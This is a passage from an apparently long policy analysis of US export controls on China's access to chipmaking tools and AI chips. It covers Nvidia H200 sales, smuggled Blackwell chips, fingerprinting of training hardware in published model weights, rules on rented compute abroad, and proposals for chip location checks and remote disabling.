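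Chinese DUV machines are closer to use. In July, a state-backed Shanghai company was reported to be making about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Analysts quoted in CNA's *China’s home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* doubted the news because earlier reports had proved false and a delivered machine still has to run day and night for a year. Even if the report is accurate, 20 machines would be less than a fifth of what Bernstein expects China to need per year, on average, in 2027 and 2028. According to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), the leading Chinese design also depends on a type of lens that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. China could therefore have a working machine and still be unable to produce it in quantity.

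### Did the controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

Critics say the controls have pushed China to build its own industry. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. In 2025, Chinese sales of deposition tools grew by 67 percent and those of dry etching tools by 37 percent.

The mechanism is plausible, because a fab that can buy the best foreign tool has little reason to risk its yield on a local one. Once it can't get the foreign tool, it buys the local one, and the local toolmaker learns from its complaints. Triolo expects the same in lithography and says Chinese DUV efforts would get "a huge shot in the arm" if ASML had to withdraw its engineers. A pseudonymous lithography specialist, Lithos Graphein, thinks the abandoned machines would pass to a Chinese lithography company, which could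 hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and collect their data. Both warnings deserve attention, although Triolo works for a consultancy whose clients include semiconductor firms. In 2024 he also predicted, in PC Gamer's *The US seeks not just to block China's access*, that a servicing ban would "inexorably degrade" the machines. His two predictions are compatible, since China could lose output in the first years and gain a toolmaking industry later.

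Supporters of the controls reply that China had chosen self-sufficiency long before they were imposed. It set up a national fund for chipmaking in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 industrial plan the following year. Jinhua, which was listed in 2018, was itself a product of this policy. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points to electric cars, where Western companies kept investing in China. Tesla helped to develop Chinese suppliers that now serve its competitors, and many of its early Chinese employees have moved to rival firms. The study does not claim that controls would have prevented this, but the example shows that open trade can also build up a Chinese competitor.

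The controls may still have sped up China's shift to local tools even though the policy came first, because a government can want local tools for years while its chipmakers keep buying foreign ones. Comparing different kinds of tool provides a rough test. Chinese firms have gained quickly in etching and deposition, where the American suppliers had to withdraw from advanced fabs, and far less in immersion lithography, where ASML could still sell many of its machines. This pattern fits the critics' argument, but lithography is also the hardest of these technologies to master, so Chinese firms would probably have made slower progress there under any rules.

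## Nvidia's AI chips in China

An AI chip needs little support from its maker once it is working in a data centre, unlike a lithography machine, so a government that regrets allowing the sale cannot recover much by withholding repairs. But the chip still loses value relative to newer ones as AI computing advances.

Since 2022, the American government has repeatedly changed which chips Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, may sell to China. Throughout these changes, Chinese developers kept using the chips they already had. When the United States allowed large sales of a fairly powerful chip in 2026, the Chinese government blocked most of the imports.

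### Four years of changing rules

Developers use AI chips to train models, which sets the models' weights, and to run the finished models, which is called inference. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for months. The chips constantly exchange data, so training speed depends on the connections between them as well as the speed of each chip.

In 2022, American rules barred exports to China of the A100 and the H100, Nvidia's best chips at the time. The rules applied to chips that combined high speed with fast connections, so Nvidia slowed the H100's connections and sold the modified chip to Chinese customers as the H800. The government barred the H800 too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed a chip with much less computing power, the H20, for the Chinese market. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to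 Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200. Though it belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100, H800 and H20, The Tech Portal's *Nvidia gears up to resume AI chip sales to China from 2026* (2025) reports that people familiar with its specifications put its performance at several times that of the H20. The newer Blackwell and Rubin generations stayed off limits.

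| Date | Chip | American decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A100, H100 | Barred |
| October 2023 | H800 | Barred, after months of legal sales |
| April 2025 | H20 | Sales halted |
| July 2025 | H20 | Sales allowed again |
| December 2025 | H200 | Sales announced; licensing rule followed in January 2026 |

Under the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews H200 applications case by case, whereas previously its default was to refuse them. Financial Express lists the conditions. Exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States for use there. Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures. The chips must pass through the United States, where an independent laboratory tests them and the government collects a 25 percent tariff.

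None of these conditions gives the United States the right to have a chip returned. Unless the chip contains a device that can locate or disable it, American officials have little control over it after delivery, so much depends on how well they choose the buyers.

There are reasons to doubt that they chose carefully. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that Nvidia also asked Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the largest Chinese buyers, to comment on the proposed licence conditions and passed their views to American officials. It is unclear whether the officials accepted any suggested changes. The Commerce Department replied that it has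 long discussed conditions with licence applicants. In October 2026 a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s even though it was on an American blacklist.

### The chips DeepSeek already had

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, 14 months after the United States barred exports of the H800 to China. DeepSeek disclosed that it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s. The ban could stop further sales but did not affect the chips already in DeepSeek's data centre.

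The number of chips DeepSeek disclosed is plausible. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a study by the nonprofit research group Unemployment Labs, estimated that training the model needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips, based on the model's size and the amount of training data. The type of chip is harder to confirm because the H800, H100 and H200 leave the same traces in a model. The technical evidence fits DeepSeek's account but can't rule out that some of the chips were H100s, which the United States did not allow DeepSeek to buy after 2022.

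Other H800s stayed in use even longer. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, disclosed that it had used them for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, and for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, more than two years after the ban. In November 2026 the newest models that Unemployment Labs could examine from Alibaba, Tencent and three other Chinese companies still showed traces of Hopper chips, though the companies may have obtained some of the chips after 2023.

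The 2023 ban did not stop Chinese developers from continuing to use H800s, but it may have limited how far they could expand, since a firm that wanted a second cluster could no longer simply order one.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

Sales of the H200 to China needed Beijing's approval as well as Washington's. Beijing reviewed each purchase because it wanted Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. Nvidia had hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 chips before the Lunar New Year in February 2026. By May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but none had received any chips. Kessler told Congress in July that "very few" had been shipped so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

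ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 H200s each, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported in August. That autumn, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. By then, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

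The American approvals covered far more chips than that. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Bureau approved 879,868, including some from Nvidia's American competitor AMD. Mathur notes in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that the congressional disclosure listed the approved orders as "not shipped". Counting licensed chips would therefore greatly exaggerate how much computing power China gained.

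Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, the main advocate of sales to China, had resigned as chief executive on 12 November, but the board reinstated him on 23 November. IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling': Tim Scott Threatens to Subpoena Lutnick* reports that the Senate Banking Committee set a hearing on the approvals for 10 December.

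The sales figure gives a rough idea of who owned the chips in Hong Kong. In October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 on China's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. The earlier price works out to about $37,500 per chip, so $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $22.5 billion. Nvidia probably charges less, since the price of a server includes other parts and a dealer's margin. But even at half the price, the quarter's sales would cover only 128,000 chips. Nvidia therefore probably did not sell most of the Hong Kong stock that quarter, which fits Tom's Hardware's August report that it was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers.

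If Nvidia still owns the chips, it could offer them to customers elsewhere. That would be the closest thing to a physical recall in the history of these controls, although the chips never reached their intended users. It is unclear what will happen to the stock. The chips are also unlikely to be used in Hong Kong, where they are now. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would need 750 megawatts, more than the roughly 581 megawatts available across all of Hong Kong's data centres.

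The longer the chips stay in Hong Kong, the more chances there are for some to leave unofficially. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had already reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

The halt also leaves Chinese companies free to buy other American chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. Filling these orders would bring Nvidia far more money than the licensed Hopper chips did.

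### Smuggled Blackwell chips

Traders in Shenzhen's electronics market openly sell Blackwell chips that Nvidia may not export to China. Chinese law does not forbid the trade. *WP*, The Insider's Russian summary of a Washington Post investigation, reports that a server with eight B300s, the most advanced Blackwell chips, cost $3 million to $3.4 million. One trader said the price had been $2 million two months earlier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution estimates that a similar server costs $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States.

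These prices suggest that controls can partly work even when some chips get through. A buyer in Shenzhen pays at least five times the American price, so a given budget buys at most a fifth as many chips. A cluster of 1,000 B300s, or 125 servers, would cost $375 million at the lower Shenzhen price and at most $75 million at Chan's. A large developer might negotiate a better price than a reporter can get from a market trader, but it would also have to find many servers at once without attracting attention.

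The number of chips that reach China this way is very uncertain, because the people involved try to leave no records. UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 2 million advanced chips arrived in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that concealed the final recipient. That would be more than twice the number the United States approved in the first six months of its H200 policy.

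American and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, partly on suspicion that it smuggled some to China. Nvidia says that Nvidia staff have inspected Megaspeed's data centres and that the data centres are legitimate.

The United States has made little visible effort to get smuggled chips back. In May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance on a possible loophole that may have let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies obtain Blackwell chips. At a hearing in July, according to AsiaOne, Republican congressman Bill Huizenga complained that the guidance let Chinese companies keep chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler answered that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves. A company that had hidden its purchases would have little reason to report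 them.

### Traces in the published models

Unemployment Labs found a way to detect Blackwell chips without visiting a data centre. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published its study on 12 November 2026. The study examined models whose weights anyone could download.

Before training begins, a computer fills a model's weights with random numbers. These depend on a starting number, called the seed, and on how the chip divides the work among its cores. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the original values. The researchers calculated the values that different seeds and chip layouts would have produced, then searched the published weights for a match. The method can also distinguish between two groups of Blackwell chips, because the B200 and B300 have 148 cores and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

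Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell. Earlier models from the same four companies matched Hopper. The researchers tried about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts, enough for some to match by accident. They calculated that the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands above random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

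This is strong evidence that the developers used Blackwell chips to create the models' starting values. It is weaker evidence about the training, since a developer could in principle start a model on one kind of chip and train it on another. Specially configured AMD chips could also produce the pattern, although the researchers ruled them out for one model and thought them very unlikely for the others. The United States also restricts exports of those AMD chips to China.

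The study can't show where the chips were or how the developers got access to them. The chips may have been smuggled into China or rented from a foreign data centre. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* cites a report that such renting was apparently legal at the time. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against it.

The researchers estimate that each training run took roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, though they are not confident in these numbers. If the estimates are about right, a developer could train a leading model with a tiny fraction of the chips that China reportedly received covertly. An export control that stops nine chips in ten might still let through enough for one or two such models. It would do more to limit how many models Chinese developers can train at once and how many users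 they can serve.

### How fast a fixed stock of chips ages

Suppose that a control stops all new chips from reaching the follower, which has to make do with the chips it already owns. Some of these fail each year, while the leader keeps adding more and better ones. The follower's computing power as a share of the leader's then shrinks to

((1 − d) ÷ g)^t

of its original value after t years. Here d is the fraction of the follower's chips that fail each year, and g is the factor by which the leader's total computing power grows each year.

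If a tenth of the follower's chips fail each year and the leader's computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, the ratio of the follower's computing power to the leader's falls in two years to (0.9 ÷ 2.5)², or 13 percent, of its initial value. A follower that began with a fifth of the leader's computing power would then have about 2.6 percent of it.

Nvidia's sales provide a rough check on the growth factor. Its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 2.1 times that of a year earlier. If sales grew at that rate for many years, the total stock would eventually grow at the same rate. But revenue is an imperfect measure of computing power. Newer chips usually do more work per dollar, so computing power may grow faster than sales, while higher prices can raise revenue without adding chips. The revenue figure also covers sales worldwide, and one year of growth may not continue.

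The 10 percent failure rate is an assumption, but the result depends more on the growth factor. The table shows how much of the follower's original share remains after two years.

| Yearly growth of the leader's computing power | No chips fail | 10 percent fail each year | 20 percent fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 23% | 18% | 15% |
| 2.5 times | 16% | 13% | 10% |
| 3 times | 11% | 9% | 7% |

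In each case the follower keeps most of its chips but loses more than three quarters of its relative position. A control on new sales can therefore restore a lead in computing power even if it recovers none of the chips already sold. This gives chip controls a large advantage over controls on the machines that made Soviet submarine propellers, because the propellers stayed useful for decades.

The calculation assumes that the follower gets no new chips, but China gets licensed chips, smuggled chips and chips made by Chinese companies. Suppose the leader starts with 1,000 units of computing power and multiplies that by 2.1 each year, while the follower starts with 200, or 20 percent as much, and loses a tenth each year. With no new chips, the follower has 162 units after two years, or 3.7 percent of the leader's 4,410. If it adds 100 units a year, it has 352, or 8 percent. It falls behind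 in both cases, but with the new chips it keeps 40 percent of its original share instead of 18 percent.

A follower can also do as much as before even when its share falls. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s could train another model of V3's size as long as they kept working, and better training methods might make that model more capable than V3. Chinese buyers clearly did not consider the H200 obsolete in 2026, since they were paying three times the previous year's price for it.

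Models trained before the chips wear out also remain usable. DeepSeek-V3, for example, can run without its original training cluster, and its weights are already public. If a model provides a threshold capability, its owner keeps that capability however small the owner's share of the world's computing power becomes. The ageing calculation is therefore a good guide to who can build the most advanced models next, but not to what a country can do with the models it already has.

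### Would selling chips slow China's own industry?

Huang argues that banning sales strengthens Nvidia's Chinese competitors by giving them the market to themselves. In remarks prepared for Congress on 1 December 2026, he wrote that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build its own industry. *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (Korea Times, 2026) summarises his broader argument that Chinese companies will come to depend on American technology if they can buy it. He has also valued China's AI market at $50 billion.

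Some American officials accepted a version of this argument. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, they seem to have concluded that selling China the H200 while withholding Blackwell and Rubin could slow its push for independence without giving up the American lead.

The opposing argument is that computing power is what Chinese developers lack most, so every good chip sold to them narrows the gap. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI developer Anthropic, wrote in January that not selling chips to China was the right strategy because sales would boost Chinese industry. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia profits from selling to them. But Chinese firms also describe a shortage. After the American government moved to restrict rented computing, Tencent's president said the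 rule "sets everyone back in China", The Indian Express reported.

Revenue from licensed chips has so far been a weak reason to sell them. The $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper products was about 2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue that quarter. A fully open Chinese market would be worth much more, but a large part of its value would come from the advanced chips the United States most wants to withhold.

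Another problem with the dependence argument is that the Chinese government understands it too. In July it was reportedly prepared to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s for training while telling companies to use Chinese chips for inference. This suggests that Chinese officials agree with Huang that large imports could hold back their own chipmakers. It also means that the United States can't create the dependence he describes simply by allowing sales, because Beijing can let in enough American chips to train its best models and reserve the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers.

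Much of the disagreement is about whether an imported chip replaces a Chinese one or adds to China's supply. If Chinese factories are already making as many AI chips as they can, a ban on imports can't make them produce more in the short run, and each H200 adds to China's total. If the factories have spare capacity but too few orders, an H200 may take the place of a Chinese chip. Huang's argument would then be much stronger, because the lost orders would also deprive Chinese chipmakers of money and experience.

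The high prices for H200 servers suggest that Chinese chips could not meet the demand for training in 2026. Fedasiuk and Torres's high estimate of Chinese lithography capacity is evidence against this, but many of the lithography machines may be used to make other chips.

The best test would be actual Chinese chip output, and market share is a poor substitute for it. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, claims that domestic chips have cornered the Chinese market, and Huang has told investors that Nvidia's share fell from 95 percent to zero. But because Nvidia was largely shut out, Chinese suppliers could have nearly the whole legal market and still make too few chips.

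Suppose, using invented figures, that Chinese fabs use 100,000 wafers a year for AI chips and that each wafer has room for 60 chips. At a yield of 40 percent, they would make 2.4 million working chips. If three of these did the work of one H200, that output would equal 800,000 H200s, and the 879,868 chips the United States approved would roughly double China's supply for that year. At a yield of 20 percent, the output would equal only 400,000 H200s, and the approved chips would more than triple the supply. One year's figure could show how much a sale adds, but testing Huang's prediction would require tracking output over several years to see whether it grew faster when imports were scarce.

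The test must also cover what the chips can do. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and failed, according to Tom's Hardware. But the Chinese company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI chips, and Unemployment Labs found no trace of Nvidia hardware in the weights. If those chips were Chinese, at least one developer has already trained a model without Nvidia, and training is the job for which Chinese companies have been most eager to buy the H200.

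## Computing power rented from data centres abroad

A Chinese company can rent time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Singapore instead of importing them. The data centre's operator can cut off that access within minutes, but nobody outside China can cut DeepSeek off from the chips in its own data centre.

Chinese developers rented chips in data centres abroad while American rules barred them from buying the same chips. On 19 November 2026 a rule took effect that requires a licence for large rentals, including some rentals of chips that left the United States long ago. This is the closest that current law comes to recalling computing power. But the American government cannot close a customer's account at a data centre in Malaysia, so the rule depends on putting pressure on the operator.

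### How Chinese firms came to rent barred chips

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and repeated this view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau reasoned that the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

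The chip controls left this advice in place. In October 2023 the Bureau required a licence for advanced chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. It did not specify whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company if a Malaysian firm bought it and rented it to that company. According to an article in National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Smugglers probably took some of these chips on to China, but a Chinese company that could apparently rent them lawfully had less reason to risk smuggling.

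The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, in January 2025. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it did not replace it for 18 months.

### What ending a rental recovers

When an operator ends a rental, the customer loses the computing power at once and the operator can sell it to someone else. Suppose, for illustration, a country rents 40 percent of its computing power abroad and owns the rest. If every rental ended on the same day, its share of the world's computing power would fall by 40 percent. Under the earlier assumptions about ageing, in which a tenth of the chips fail and the leader's computing power grows by a factor of 2.1 each year, a country that added no chips would take about seven months for its share to fall as much. Ending the rentals therefore causes a large but one-time loss, and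 the country can recover some of it by buying or smuggling chips.

Developers save copies of a model during training, so a developer that loses its rented chips halfway through can download the latest copy and continue elsewhere. If the model is already finished, ending the rental only stops the developer from using those chips to train the next one.

### The threshold in section 744.24

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms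 embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Being aware of a high probability that the chips are going to such a data centre counts as knowing.

The Bureau set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × length of the numbers in bits

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Most of what a chip does when it trains or runs a model consists of these operations. An H100 can perform almost 495 trillion of them per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758 chips. National Law Review made the same calculation for newer chips.

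| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have been well above the threshold, at about 32 million, because Nvidia had slowed only the connections between them. But a rental below the threshold can still be useful. Unemployment Labs' lowest estimate for training one of the six Chinese models was 500 Blackwell chips for two months. A developer could do the same work in three months with 333 B200s, which would be just under the threshold.

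The Bureau counts all the computing power that a data centre provides to the listed companies, so two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together exceed the limit. It also combines the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share work over a network. A developer who split one training run between two sites would probably link them. But a developer who rented 700 H100s from each of two unconnected operators, and ran separate jobs at each, might stay below the limit at both.

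According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the licence requirement also applies when the data centre's customer comes from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

### Chips that are already abroad

Most export controls no longer affect a lawful shipment once it has arrived. But if a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese companies, this rule requires the operator to have a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. The Bureau treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", although the chip stays in the same rack. Suppliers who ship chips without a licence must now warn the recipient about this requirement.

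Operators that were already renting out more than the threshold when the Bureau published the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they wish to continue. The Bureau reviews applications case by case, so it may let some of these contracts continue.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for the users of online shops and social media. The exporter must report the arrangement to the Bureau, and the customer may use the computing power only for such systems. The Bureau considers them less of a security threat, but the exception is difficult to police because the same chips could also train a language model. To detect this, the operator would have to know what its customer's programs do, or at least notice that a steady load had replaced one that rose and fell with the number of users.

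The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. The Bureau considers chips in these countries unusually likely to be diverted. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends the Bureau monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight, a licence requirement also applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved firms.

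American cloud companies' data centres abroad have no similar exemption from section 744.24. But the section does not apply to data centres in the United States, because chips there have never been exported, so this rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting Nvidia chips in Virginia. The government can at least question and prosecute an American operator more easily than a foreign one.

### How the Bureau would learn of a breach

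The Bureau has no inspectors based in Malaysian data centres and relies mainly on the companies in the supply chain to check one another. A supplier must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the operator cannot or will not provide enough information, the Bureau presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. The supplier must then keep the records, according to another article in the National Law Review (2026).

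This arrangement resembles the safeguards the Bucy task force distrusted in 1976, when computer sellers had to report on their own customers. The presumption of knowledge makes it somewhat stronger, because a supplier can no longer protect itself by not asking questions. But the supplier has only the information the operator provides, and a Chinese company can rent through a firm whose owners are hard to trace.

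Foreign governments could help. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. These figures would show the size of a data centre but not who is using it. At about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, a customer at the threshold of 758 H100s would use roughly one megawatt, only a tenth of the load in a 10-megawatt data centre.

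The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. It seems unlikely to do this to Singapore or Brazil over a few hundred chips.

### The threat to withhold the next chips

An operator that ignores the 90-day deadline will "face future export restrictions". This threat gives the same kind of leverage as withholding spare parts for a lithography machine, except that the operator needs new chips to stay competitive, not to keep its old ones running. A large cloud company that plans to buy Nvidia's next two generations of chips could lose a lot by ignoring the deadline, but if half of its customers are Chinese, it could also lose a lot by obeying.

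The threat is weakest against a company that has no plans to grow. An owner who bought one cluster for one Chinese customer could rent it out until the chips wore out, then close the business without buying more. The US government could still add the owner to the Entity List, and American banks and suppliers might then avoid it, but the Chinese customer would keep using the chips in the meantime.

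### Does the law cover a service?

The Bureau's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the Act allows the Bureau to regulate a service that one foreign company provides to another. The Bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed new powers for this, but Congress has not passed it. According to the Bureau's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

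The Bureau's position is strongest for chips that have not yet left the supplier, because it can apply its ordinary end-use rules and treat renting to Chinese companies as the forbidden purpose. For chips already abroad, it has to argue that a change of customer amounts to a transfer of the chip.

That argument is harder to apply to an operator that has had the same Chinese customer since 2024, because neither the chip nor its use has changed. WilmerHale note that the rule does not identify which prohibition the operator would break by continuing without a licence. The wording about future restrictions suggests a practical way around this gap, since the Bureau can refuse the operator's next order without proving that the old contract is illegal. An operator that wants more chips has little reason to test the question in court.

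### Was renting already illegal?

The Bureau claims that some of these rentals have been unlawful since 2023. In its view, the phrase "for an entity" always covered chips sent abroad on behalf of a Chinese company, such as one that is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the centre's computing power. It advises companies that have broken this requirement to report themselves.

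The older requirement and the new threshold can give different results. If a Chinese customer rents 6,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a data centre, the Bureau could claim that the supplier needed a licence from the start. If the customer rents 4,000, which is less than half, only the new section applies.

Lawyers have been sceptical of the claim. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's statements about past arrangements "significant but contestable". Legal 500 says that American controls did not bar such access before the new rule. The Bureau's 2009 and 2014 advice supports the lawyers, as does its 2025 announcement that it would not enforce restrictions that might have limited rentals. In the Bureau's favour, the phrase "for an entity" is broad, and the earlier advice concerned computing services in general, not chips bought specially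 for a Chinese customer.

If the Bureau is right, it has more power over old chips than the new rule alone would give it. The general prohibition on servicing or financing goods after a known violation could then apply to the whole cluster, and suppliers might have to stop supporting it. But the claim may discourage the disclosures the Bureau wants. An operator that applies for a licence before February has to describe its Chinese customers, and in doing so may reveal what the Bureau considers three years of violations.

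### The first weeks, and China's response

As of early December 2026, no contract was publicly known to have ended or moved because of the rule. That is weak evidence about the rule's effect, because operators had until February to apply and some may have been waiting to see whether the government would reconsider. The Bureau was also accepting comments on the rule until January.

On 17 November China's commerce ministry said it would take unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). President Xi received President Trump in Shenzhen that week, and the Chinese account of their meeting did not mention chips, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* points out. China had a reason to wait, since a truce that keeps American tariffs down was due to expire on 10 January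 2027.

China also has the means to respond. It had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to end in late November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Martin, in *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*, describes Chinese decrees that allow the authorities to seize the assets of multinationals that comply with certain foreign export controls. A cloud company with offices in China could therefore face much the same dilemma as ASML under a servicing ban, though a Malaysian operator with no assets in China would have less to fear. Martin also reports that on 30 November China announced plans to restrict exports of humanoid robots, but does not connect this to the chip rule.

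### Checking where a chip is

A chip maker could instead build part of the recall into the chip. The simplest version is a location check. A server in a known place sends the chip a question, and the chip answers with a signature that only it can produce. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance in kilometres = 200 × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

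If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but making it seem closer would require someone to have extracted the chip's secret key.

A location check would help the Bureau find out that a chip had gone missing, but it would not recover the chip. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline, and the Bureau would then know only that it had stopped responding. Nor would the check detect rentals, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is at the location listed on its export papers.

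The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to tell the Bureau if they learned that a chip had been diverted or its location check tampered with. As introduced, the bill does not require a means of switching chips off, though it would have officials study further security mechanisms. The bill would not add anything to the chips China already has.

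### Switching chips off from a distance

Remote disabling would come closer to a true recall. A chip could be designed to shut down on receiving a signed command, but its owner might block the command by taking the chip offline. A more robust design would shut the chip down unless it received a new permit every few months. This would work on smuggled chips as well as rented ones, if the owner could not forge the permit or remove the mechanism.

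Nvidia opposed both ideas in August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches or back doors and should not have any. He argued that a built-in weakness would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He also rejected the comparison with software for finding a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use it. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing these measures, but the security problem is real. A thief who obtained the key a government uses to shut down a smuggled cluster could also shut down the computers of a hospital or a bank. A location check carries less of this risk because it can only report where a chip is.

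At the end of July 2025, before Nvidia published these objections, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, citing the American proposals for tracking chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The regulator may have believed the allegation, or it may have wanted a reason to steer buyers towards Chinese chips, which was already government policy.

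A disabling feature that buyers know about makes the chip less valuable to them. Suppose a company expects to use a chip for four years and thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that the US government will switch it off before the year's work begins. The company can expect, on average, 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 3.1 years of use, so it should be willing to pay almost a quarter less. A company that runs an essential service on the chip would want a larger discount, or would buy a Chinese chip that the US government could not switch off.

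Chinese buyers were paying at least five times the American price for smuggled Blackwell servers in 2026, so many would probably have accepted the risk while good Chinese chips were scarce. The feature would hurt sales more once buyers had a reasonable substitute. It could also put off buyers in countries that the United States does not want to restrict, much as the satellite rules led European manufacturers to design satellites without American parts. The first time Washington switched off a large cluster, buyers everywhere would see the risk as greater, and older chips without the feature would become more valuable.

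## AI models: published weights, copied outputs and closed accounts

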